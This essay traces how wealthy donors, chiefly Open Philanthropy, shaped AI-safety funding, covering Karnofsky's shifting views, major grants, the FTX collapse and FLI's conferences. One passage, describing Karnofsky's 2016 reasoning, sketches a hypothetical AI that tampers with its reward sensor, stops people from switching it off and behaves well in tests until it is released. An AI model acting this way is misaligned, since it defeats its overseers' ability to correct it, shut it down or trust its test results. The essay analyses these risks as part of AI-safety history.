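Karnofsky and Tallinn still disagreed in mid-June. Karnofsky had said during the exchange that he could change his mind if he heard a convincing argument about AI itself or saw a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did.

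### The 2012 critique

People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, and in 2012 Karnofsky explained at length, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, why it would not recommend a donation. He posted the critique on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. His main objections to its ideas were these:

- Even an AGI that experts had carefully designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. He imagined 100 of the world's best-qualified people checking the design and approving it, and still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
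- The institute had ignored the difference between tools and agents, and by encouraging people to build agents it might make a catastrophe more likely.
- The institute's predictions were so specific that its theory of Friendly AI would probably turn out to be irrelevant.

Karnofsky also thought the institute was weak. It had few achievements or endorsements, and its staff seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget that year. Karnofsky said withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it. He said donors who cared about human extinction could save their money in a fund and give it to other organisations later.

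Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, had read a draft and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. He wrote in the comments that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

One commenter, a systems administrator, said that when one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act on the answer because he did not want to keep being interrupted. This was a good prediction about tools, as AI companies have since done much the same and now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

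### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He had expected them to have strong reasons for dismissing the risk, but found that most of their colleagues were not interested in it or were afraid of looking unserious if they talked about it. In 2014 he began a formal investigation, and his team interviewed three senior computer scientists. That June he wrote that he was trying to find out whether researchers had good reasons to do nothing yet or were simply failing to act. He guessed the latter.

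*Superintelligence* influenced Karnofsky the most, though he had skimmed it before publication and thought it was a clearer version of what MIRI had been saying for years. He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. But public figures praised the book, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. FLI's 2015 conference then convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

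Karnofsky's 2016 account gives several smaller reasons. Recent progress in machine learning had made agents look easier to build than he had assumed. MIRI had become better organised. After more conversations with staff at MIRI and FHI, he no longer thought they relied on the argument that even a minute chance of catastrophe justifies any effort, because they usually claimed a probability of at least 1 or 10 per cent. He had also become closer to effective altruism, and he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thought his social circle had played a fairly minor part, though people are not well placed to judge this about themselves.

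He had not quite got either of the two things he asked Tallinn for in 2011. No argument about AI had won him over by itself, and the experts had not reached a consensus. He had come to believe that no group of experts on the subject existed, that no academic field covered the risk, and that Bostrom and MIRI's staff had thought about it as carefully as anybody.

This was a reasonable response to what he had found, but the absence of good counterarguments is weak evidence that a claim is true. Open Philanthropy interpreted the open letter that followed the conference rather generously. It saw reason for concern if the researchers who signed were really worried about losing control of AI, and also if they had signed without thinking about the question, because then qualified people were not paying attention. On this reasoning, the letter could hardly have reduced Open Philanthropy's concern.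 Only a strong rebuttal could have, and few researchers had a reason to spend time writing one.

Karnofsky held off on starting a grants programme after he came to believe AI risk was important, because he worried that Musk's gift and the attention to *Superintelligence* had already brought enough money into the field. During 2015 Open Philanthropy helped to fund FLI's grants and paid Daniel Dewey, a former FHI researcher, to survey the field. That year Karnofsky also came to expect "transformative AI" sooner. Open Philanthropy used this term for AI that brings a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. By 2016 he was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

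This history is a little discouraging for anyone planning to cultivate donors. Nine years passed between Karnofsky's first conversations with advocates and the grants programme, and the most direct attempt to persuade him seems to have failed. A popular book and a conference, both of which had new people making the case, did more to persuade him.

### How much came from how few

Estimates of AI safety funding cover different things, so comparing them directly doesn't give each donor's share. The figures below still show how much a single donor could give relative to the rest of the field.

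| Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $0.54 million | The Singularity Institute's budget | Karnofsky |
| About 2015 | $2 million a year | MIRI's and FHI's budgets together | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2015 | $10 million | Musk's gift to FLI, for several years of grants | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Spending by the whole field | CEA |
| To 2023 | $330 million | Open Philanthropy's grants in the field since its programme began | Campos and Schiff |

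Spread evenly over three years, Musk's gift to FLI would have been about $3.3 million a year, more than MIRI and FHI spent together and about 60 per cent of the three sums combined. Open Philanthropy's $330 million averages roughly $41 million a year from 2016 to 2023, six times CEA's estimate of what the whole field spent in 2016. Its annual giving grew a lot over that period, and the total includes $30 million for OpenAI, which was building AGI as well as studying its risks. But no other donor before 2022 gave on this scale.

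### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the field seemed to have found a second donor of the same size. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with several colleagues to pay for work on humanity's long-term future. They planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run the fund. It had committed about $132 million by the end of June and about $160 million by September, though AI was only one of its causes.

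In November FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money and found that much of it was gone. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The $160 million was the total promised, so it overstates what people received. Some had hired staff or given up other jobs expecting grants that never arrived. Others had to return money. Effective Ventures, the charity that then included CEA, agreed to repay about $27 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The field also lost the much larger sums it had expected in later years.

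The grantmakers had been looking for good projects, and few of them could have audited a cryptocurrency exchange. But a field with thousands of small donors would not have lost so much funding in one week.

### Patient money and its price

The best defence of relying on rich donors is that they funded unpopular work for years before it had results. Yudkowsky evidently wrote, in a comment under the 2012 critique, that neither he nor the people he had hoped would run the Singularity Institute had been able to run it well. The institute lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving. A public appeal would probably have raised very little in those years, when many people laughed at the subject, as Karnofsky complained in 2010. This is harder to claim about later years, because the field hardly tried to reach the public, even when *Superintelligence* was selling well.

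Patient donors could also let bad management continue. They kept the Singularity Institute alive through the theft and through the years when nobody asked its advisers for advice. Karnofsky's refusal to recommend the institute put some pressure on it to change, although Muehlhauser had begun his reforms before Karnofsky's critique appeared.

The main objection is that the donors' opinions shaped what the field worked on. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few people a great deal of influence over its priorities, so when Karnofsky changed his mind, the use of a very large fortune changed too. Campos and Schiff say the importance of this money is difficult to overstate, and argue that it let Open Philanthropy spread its strategic preferences through the field in many ways.

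Karnofsky also wrote in the 2016 account that he would give more weight to arguments that were popular among effective altruists, and that he wanted to fund the growth of their movement. The movement then supplied many of the arguments, some of the people who judged them and many of the grant recipients. Karnofsky still openly objected to some of its ideas and organisations, but a researcher who thought the whole approach was mistaken had few other places to ask for money.

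### New donors by 2026

An editor's note added to *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) says that Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024. When the organisation became Coefficient Giving in 2025, it said it wanted to work with more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. That could make the field less dependent on one couple, although the same staff would still advise many of the new donors.

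The largest new promises come from people and organisations that own shares in AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its non-profit foundation would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Neither promise is specifically for work on AI risk, and most of the money has yet to arrive. But 1 per cent of the foundation's $25 billion would be $250 million, about three-quarters of what Open Philanthropy had granted in the field by 2023.

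This money could end the funding shortage that made early advocates dependent on a few donors. It could also worsen the problem of donors' opinions. Martin had no obvious financial interest in what FHI concluded about AI, but a researcher who wants governments to stop the training of larger models may soon have to apply for a grant from people whose shares would lose value if governments agreed.

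## How did Open Philanthropy decide what to fund?

In May 2016 Karnofsky explained on Open Philanthropy's blog why AI risk would be a major priority that year. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was making a bigger bet on AI than on its other causes, mainly by committing senior staff time. Staff were scarcer than money, and few projects in the field were ready for a grant.

Open Philanthropy judged a cause by its importance, its neglectedness (how little others were doing about it) and its tractability (how much progress extra work could make). Karnofsky had long thought AI risk was important and neglected, but had doubted that anyone could do useful work on it so far in advance. By 2016 he had heard about technical problems that researchers could start on. One concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much of a numerical reward as it can. A program that plays a video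 game can raise its score only by playing well, but a much more capable system might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and to stop people from switching it off. It might behave well in every test and start doing these things only after its release.

Karnofsky was most concerned about misuse and accidents. He gave lower priority to job losses because he expected them to come gradually, to do less damage than a global catastrophe, and to attract other people's attention anyway. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were so high that even a fairly small chance deserved a lot of work.

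### A 10 per cent chance within 20 years

The urgency came from Karnofsky's (2016) forecast, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. He did not want to rely on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, an argument he had criticised in the past. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5 per cent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

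Karnofsky had some survey evidence from Bostrom and Vincent Müller, who had asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave the survey little weight because he thought most people had answered without much thought. He also worried that researchers who took part in such surveys might be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

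He relied more on long discussions with three machine learning researchers, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, whom he described as close friends. They and three other early-career researchers were writing a list of the main things people could do and AI could not. The list did not seem especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Further work on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, might solve many of the problems. Taken together, the group's estimates implied a probability of 10 per cent or more.

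Karnofsky admitted that his advisers were junior and unrepresentative. Much of his evidence came from conversations that nobody had written up, so he did not expect to convince outsiders. His objection to the surveys also applies to his friends, because people who will spend months on a speculative list of the obstacles to transformative AI are probably more inclined than their colleagues to think it is possible.

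He was willing to fund the work even if there was a 90 per cent chance that nothing would happen by 2036. He favoured "hits-based giving", accepting that many grants will fail in return for a small chance of a very large success. He also thought 20 years was a short time for a philanthropist, because a new field takes a long time to grow.

Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, explained the plan a year later in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He thought a good outcome was much more likely if a profession devoted to the dangers of transformative AI had existed for years, with members who criticised each other's work, than if the technology took people by surprise and hardly anybody had worked on its dangers full time. Nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future, but Open Philanthropy could count the people and papers in a field. This is a practical measure,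 though a field can grow quickly without making AI any safer.

### Reasons to avoid publicity

Karnofsky's May 2016 statement contains the clearest explanation of why such a wealthy funder spent so little on reaching the public. He thought publicity about AI risk would produce crude or exaggerated coverage, and that it already had to some degree. The coverage might lead governments to regulate too early. Researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the danger, and Open Philanthropy needed their help.

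He thought regulating AI would probably do no good at the time and might do harm by slowing down useful, low-risk systems or pushing research underground or abroad. He was even wary of paying people to study misuse, because they would have an incentive to attract attention to their subject. He was willing to support an institution that publicly analysed whether governments should act, even if it spent years arguing only against regulation.

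To reduce the risk of doing harm, he wanted Open Philanthropy to be as well connected as possible to both leading AI researchers and the organisations most worried about AI, and to ask for a lot of advice before it made major grants. It had contacts in both groups. Dewey had worked at FHI and FLI, and some of the staff were close to researchers at top institutions.

Listening to experts is sensible for a funder entering a technical subject, since they can point out a mistake before it becomes expensive. But AI researchers had their own reasons to dislike regulation. If a funder counts their hostility as a harm to avoid, the researchers gain some control over what the funder is willing to say in public, and voters had no similar influence.

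### The doubts Karnofsky listed

Karnofsky ended by listing his reservations. His forecast could be wrong. Preventing catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy, or planning for a distant technology might be futile. AI companies and other donors might do all the necessary work themselves. Open Philanthropy could add to the bad press coverage. He also saw a risk that he was in an "echo chamber", where his closest advisers and the effective altruism community strengthened each other's belief that AI risk was important.

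He did not list the possibility that his grants would help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. He knew that a race between institutions could make them careless, but he expected AI progress to be good for the world overall. When someone asked about slowing AI down in 2017, Dewey replied that Open Philanthropy had no very good way to do it, because so much money was going toward speeding it up. He was also unsure that slowing it down would help, since a lot of safety research requires fairly capable systems to study.

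### What the money bought

According to the University of Oxford's impact study, Open Philanthropy committed $114.8 million to AI risk between 2015 and 2020. The grants below are a selection, and some came after 2020.

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) describes one of the first large grants, $5.56 million over five years for a new academic centre led by Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research. Its study of past philanthropy also suggested that successful efforts to build a field very often included new centres. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), from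 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, records a renewal of $11.96 million.

With the first grant, Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Recording this was good practice because it gave the staff something definite to check. The test was a little weak, though, since just one of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers could decide that the reputation was good enough.

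The fellowships funded doctoral students. In the first year, Open Philanthropy chose seven of more than 180 applicants, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018). The matching pages for 2019 through 2022 bring the total to 40 students and about $8.7 million. Open Philanthropy wanted strong researchers who would make the long-term effects of AI central to their work. In 2021 it accepted only four of 397 applicants, evidently preferring to leave money unspent rather than lower its standard.

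Some grants went to individual professors. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019) lists $1.11 million for students working under Steinhardt, one of the three friends behind the 2016 forecast. Dewey said he preferred to get to know professors and their students before funding them, because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain in a call for proposals. This probably led to better projects, but it took a lot of staff time and favoured people already in touch with the funder.

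Very little money went to reaching a wider audience. Good Ventures' *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible* (2020) records $17,000 for a firm to publicise Russell's book on controlling AI. Open Philanthropy also paid the writer Brian Christian $60,859 to promote *The Alignment Problem*, which it hoped would interest "academics and others" in the subject.

| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Source |
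|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Steinhardt's students at Berkeley, 2019 | $1.11 million | Longterm Wiki |
| Academic centres | Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 and 2021 | $17.51 million | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures |
| Fellowships | 40 doctoral students, 2018 to 2022 | $8.71 million | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures |
| Partnership with a laboratory | OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | Open Philanthropy |
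| Policy institutes | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2019 and 2021 | $101.92 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Public communication | Publicity for two books | $0.08 million | Good Ventures; Open Philanthropy |

Among the grants in the table, the policy institute received about 1,300 times as much as the publicity for the two books. This slightly overstates the difference, because the institute also advised the press and the table omits many smaller grants. The OpenAI grant and the Georgetown centre's first $55 million made up about three-quarters of everything Open Philanthropy had committed to AI risk by 2020, if Oxford's total includes both in full.

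### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

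OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with this larger proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any organisation that only studied the risks. It also expected that working closely with OpenAI would help it react to events it could not predict and make safety research more respectable. The grant bought Open Philanthropy a place inside a laboratory, which let it skip some steps in the theory of change.

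Open Philanthropy also disclosed some close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing the conflict of interest, but disclosure did not remove it. It had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable laboratories largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked for OpenAI. The advisers may well have been right about OpenAI's importance. But in its 2016 statement, Open Philanthropy had promised to seek advice from a range of people to protect against mistakes, and some of the advice on this decision came from people with a direct interest in the outcome. Open Philanthropy also consulted other laboratories and safety organisations.

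Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money mattered little to OpenAI, so it must have wanted the approval of a funder known for its concern about safety. The size of the grant supports the first part of this argument, since $30 million was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged.

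A contributor to the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* gave a more ordinary explanation, that young organisations often offer board seats to major backers. The contributor added that Sam Altman had been happy to have Karnofsky join but did not seem to need him to. This weakens Hoffman's suggestion of a trade, but it doesn't affect his point about approval, because the grant could make OpenAI look safer whether or not Altman wanted that.

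Open Philanthropy planned to ask at the end of the three years whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. These were the right questions, but Open Philanthropy would have to judge the results of its own executive director's work.

### What was worth funding in policy?

Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, where he led much of its work on policy. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), he drew inspiration from philanthropy at the end of the Soviet Union. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations were funding a task force on nuclear proliferation, whose researchers warned that Soviet weapons might fall into the wrong hands. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. That year the senators introduced legislation to fund a programme for securing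 and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads.

This is a strong example of elite persuasion, and Nunn himself said the report had an "astounding effect". But one of Muehlhauser's notes quotes a memoir in which Ash Carter and William Perry, who were both involved, recall that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The foundations may have improved the law or sped up its passage without being the reason it existed. The danger was also much easier to see than AI risk, since everyone agreed that the warheads were real.

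Muehlhauser's main difficulty was that he often couldn't tell whether success would be good or bad. Stricter rules in America and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or they might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. He called this "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative.

One of his notes gives a simple calculation. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected benefit is

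0.40 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.

To see what sign uncertainty does, suppose that the 40 per cent divides into a 25 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 15 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. These last figures are only illustrative. The expected benefit is now

(0.25 × 100) − (0.15 × 100) = 10 units, or one unit for every $100,000.

The grant now costs four times as much for the same benefit, although it is just as likely to have some effect. Many policy ideas therefore fell below Open Philanthropy's standard.

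Open Philanthropy preferred to fund research into which policies would help, training and advice for officials, and the careers of people who might later work on the problem. It also funded research and advocacy on a few goals it was more confident about, such as better ways to check that an AI system is reliable. Muehlhauser praised some work that was not about transformative AI but that he thought would help, including AI seminars for congressional staff and data on the supply of computer chips. Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for the Governance of AI, the former FHI programme, $2.54 million over two years to do research and train newcomers.

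By far the largest policy grant was for starting a think tank in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) describes the grant of $55 million over five years to the centre, known as CSET. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy thought national security officials focused too much on being ahead in technology, which does not prevent accidents and can encourage an arms race. It wanted them to hear this from people they already respected. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

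Open Philanthropy repeated its warning about regulation when it announced this grant. It worried that CSET would draw officials' attention to AI too soon, but trusted CSET to communicate carefully. Its restraint was narrower than in 2016, since it was now paying to bring AI to officials' attention while still trying to control how they heard about it. CSET later reported more than $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025 and named Open Philanthropy as its main funder.

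### Which fears came true?

The premature regulation that Karnofsky feared had not arrived by the end of 2022, although *Superintelligence* and Musk's warnings had reached millions of people. This suggests that he overestimated how easily publicity leads to law. It is weak evidence about what a public campaign for regulation would do, because hardly anybody had tried one before 2023. He was also writing about the AI of 2016, and reasons not to regulate those systems are little help in deciding when to start preparing rules for much more powerful ones.

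His fear of hostile researchers looked exaggerated even at the time. In his conversations that spring, he had met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, and Dewey reported in 2017 that finding common ground was easier than expected. The most hostile researchers may have refused to talk to either of them. Dewey had also seen few other funders enter the field, so the worry that Open Philanthropy would be superfluous had not come true.

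The bet on timing has held up well. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that deep learning and perhaps one to three further breakthroughs might be enough for transformative AI, and most progress since then has come from extending deep learning. Amodei's claim in 2026 that self-improvement had begun also supports the bet. The 20-year forecast runs until 2036, and one outcome cannot prove that 10 per cent was the right probability. But a funder that had waited for expert consensus would have started much too late.

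This success makes the echo chamber harder to judge. Karnofsky's friends saw the importance of deep learning earlier than many senior people, and he was right to listen to them. But a good judge of technology may still be wrong about whether his own employer should receive $30 million. The same circle made the forecast, gave some of the advice on grants and included some of the people who benefited from them. A wider group of advisers might have asked in 2016 why the list of doubts left out the danger of helping laboratories build AGI faster.

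### How Open Philanthropy has judged itself

Its early assessments were modest. In 2017 Dewey thought that technical work on AI safety was going better than expected, but said of AI strategy that "we're not really sure how to build this field". In 2020 Muehlhauser suspected that the best policy work had improved the odds of a good outcome, though presumably "by only a very small amount in each case", and he was usually a little unsure whether it had helped at all.

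*Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* compared Open Philanthropy's grants that year with its plans. The organisation had continued to support Russell's centre and CSET, funded research on making AI systems harder to fool and welcomed a third class of fellows. This shows that the staff carried out their plan, which is easier to establish than whether the plan was working.

Alexander Berger, who later led the organisation, was more confident. He wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) that the early grants across all its causes were old enough to show "material signs of our impact in the world". Grantees' success is some evidence of that impact, but it also matters what they would have done without the grants. Russell, for example, would probably have continued to work on AI safety without Open Philanthropy, although he did not plan to announce a centre of that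 kind without substantial new funding.

A year earlier, in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) had listed "Hiring more aggressively on the GCR side" among the lessons learned. Berger was by then expanding the part of Open Philanthropy that worked on global catastrophic risks (GCR), including AI. Karnofsky had said in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and Berger's lesson suggests that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to address that shortage.

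## What were the private conferences for, and what came out of them?

Open Philanthropy wanted machine learning researchers as allies, but in 2014 few of them wanted their colleagues to see them discussing AI risk. FLI held three invitation-only conferences where they could discuss it: in Puerto Rico in January 2015, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, and in Puerto Rico again in January 2019. The first had the clearest results, leading to an open letter that many leading researchers signed and a grant competition for research on AI safety.

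### Who went to Puerto Rico

About 80 people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the eleven members of the committee that planned the scientific programme. The committee included all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Most of the others were professors of computer science, including Russell. Nobody from MIRI or FHI was on the committee, although Tallinn and CSER helped pay for the event. A sceptical researcher could therefore see that respected colleagues had planned the programme.

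The guests were more mixed. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano came, as did Hanson, who doubted much of what they believed. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped to launch OpenAI later that year, also came, along with economists, lawyers and Google's general counsel. Open Philanthropy paused its own investigation of AI risk when it heard about the conference, and sent two people, including Steinhardt.

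Much of the programme covered ordinary subjects such as jobs, self-driving cars and legal liability. The session on whether AI might rapidly improve itself came late on the second full day, with Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk among the speakers. On both full days, guests also had more than two hours after lunch for small discussions on the beach.

### Why the meeting was closed

FLI admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not attribute it to a speaker. FLI's stricter version also barred people from sharing any talk or statement without the speaker's permission. FLI said this would make discussion more candid.

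Some researchers worried about their reputations, as Karnofsky had found. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, repeats a story from a talk at the second conference. A young researcher had hidden his work on AI safety from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly working on it too.

If many researchers are in this position, each can believe the others would laugh, and nobody learns otherwise. A private meeting lets them find out what the others think with little risk. Once they know respected colleagues share some of their concern, they can all sign a public statement on the same day, so nobody has to go first.

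Privacy also kept reporters away from half-formed remarks about killer robots. But FLI still engaged with the press in other settings. Galef (2015) announced the letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January and listed coverage by the BBC, CNBC and many others. That June, FLI held a dinner for journalists in San Francisco.

### A letter almost anyone could sign

Russell, Tegmark and Dewey wrote the first drafts of the letter and of a longer document on research priorities, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey then worked. FLI's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), claimed that "essentially everyone" at the conference had signed the letter by the end.

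The letter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is very mild. It suggests that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, refers to danger only as "potential pitfalls", and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It asks for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

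The mild wording probably let people with very different views sign. Yudkowsky signed, and so did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. A warning about extinction would almost certainly have lost LeCun's signature and perhaps many others. But a signature is weak evidence of the signer's views on AI risk, since someone who worried only about crashes in self-driving cars could sign in good conscience.

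Journalists added some alarm that was not in the letter. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control".

The number of signatures grew quickly. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on 11 January. CIO soon reported over 1,000 names, and FHI more than 5,000. The total was nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine* printed the letter later in 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). By 2026, the counter on FLI's website had reached 11,251. The later totals include physicists, investors and a geneticist, so the first 70 names are better evidence of support within AI research.

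### The grant competition

Musk cited the letter as his reason for donating $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Nearly 300 applicants competed for the first round of grants, and on 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. It kept $4 million of Musk's money for later work.

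Musk had limited the first round to $6 million, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and that rejection might discourage talented people from working on the subject. They also valued the competition itself as the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on AI safety.

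Some of the winning researchers planned to have AI systems learn what people want by observing human behaviour. Others studied autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI, or systems that explain their decisions. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge, and MIRI received $300,000.

The competition was a flawed way to reach the future builders of AGI. FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants doubted that the money was worth the paperwork. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Even deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small grants were part of the reason.

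Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the results after a year and a half. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, though it counted workshops that grantees had only taken part in. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

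The review was fairly candid, but the people involved were not independent of the competition. Dewey had helped run it before he joined Open Philanthropy, and Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had sat on the selection panel. Amodei recommended 11 proposals for the second round. Ten went through, and four of those won grants.

The best sign of influence outside this circle came from the US National Science Foundation. One of its programme directors contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for wording like FLI's in a call for research proposals. The effect was small, but the foundation had far more money for computer science than FLI did.

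### How Asilomar produced 23 principles

The second conference was larger and had more famous guests. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Google co-founder Larry Page, Altman, Hassabis, LeCun and Amodei among them. The previous grant winners met first for a workshop on their projects. The main conference then followed the 2015 pattern, with a session on superintelligence between days on economics and law. Alexander joked that guests could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployed Go players and just happened to be nearby when Musk discussed superintelligence.

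The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wanted a statement of shared values, and its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how it got one. FLI staff collected opinions from published reports on AI and reduced them to a draft list. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups argued about the wording and sometimes wrote competing versions of a principle. FLI then asked everyone which versions they supported, and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants.

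A 90 per cent threshold favours vague wording, because 13 objectors among 120 voters can block a principle. Alexander thought most of the principles he discussed were "generic platitudes", although his girlfriend told him that arguments at some tables had nearly come to blows. Even people who agreed could have serious doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, accepted a principle against assuming upper limits on what AI could do, but he disliked its apparent hint that superhuman AI was coming soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists.

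More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives a later count of 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The figure of "several thousand" researchers in *Activism by the AI Community* therefore seems too high, unless it includes those others.

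### Race avoidance and shared benefit

One principle, "race avoidance", was that teams building AI should cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety. Two others were that AI should benefit as many people as possible and that the wealth it creates should be widely shared. None of the three assigned anyone to check whether companies complied.

The principle on racing failed. If the laboratories had been cooperating as it required, FLI would hardly have needed to publish its 2023 letter calling for a pause in the most advanced AI research. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, an article about the letter, FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre recalled the friendly mood of 2015. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said. In the same month as the letter, FLI's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) presented the Asilomar principles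 to the United Nations as one of the earliest tools for governing AI.

Shared benefit is harder to judge, because the principles did not define how much sharing would be enough. The large charitable promises from OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders fit the idea, but there is no evidence that the principles led to them. FLI was not satisfied. Its open letters include a March 2026 declaration warning that companies are racing to deploy AI and that power may end up in unaccountable institutions.

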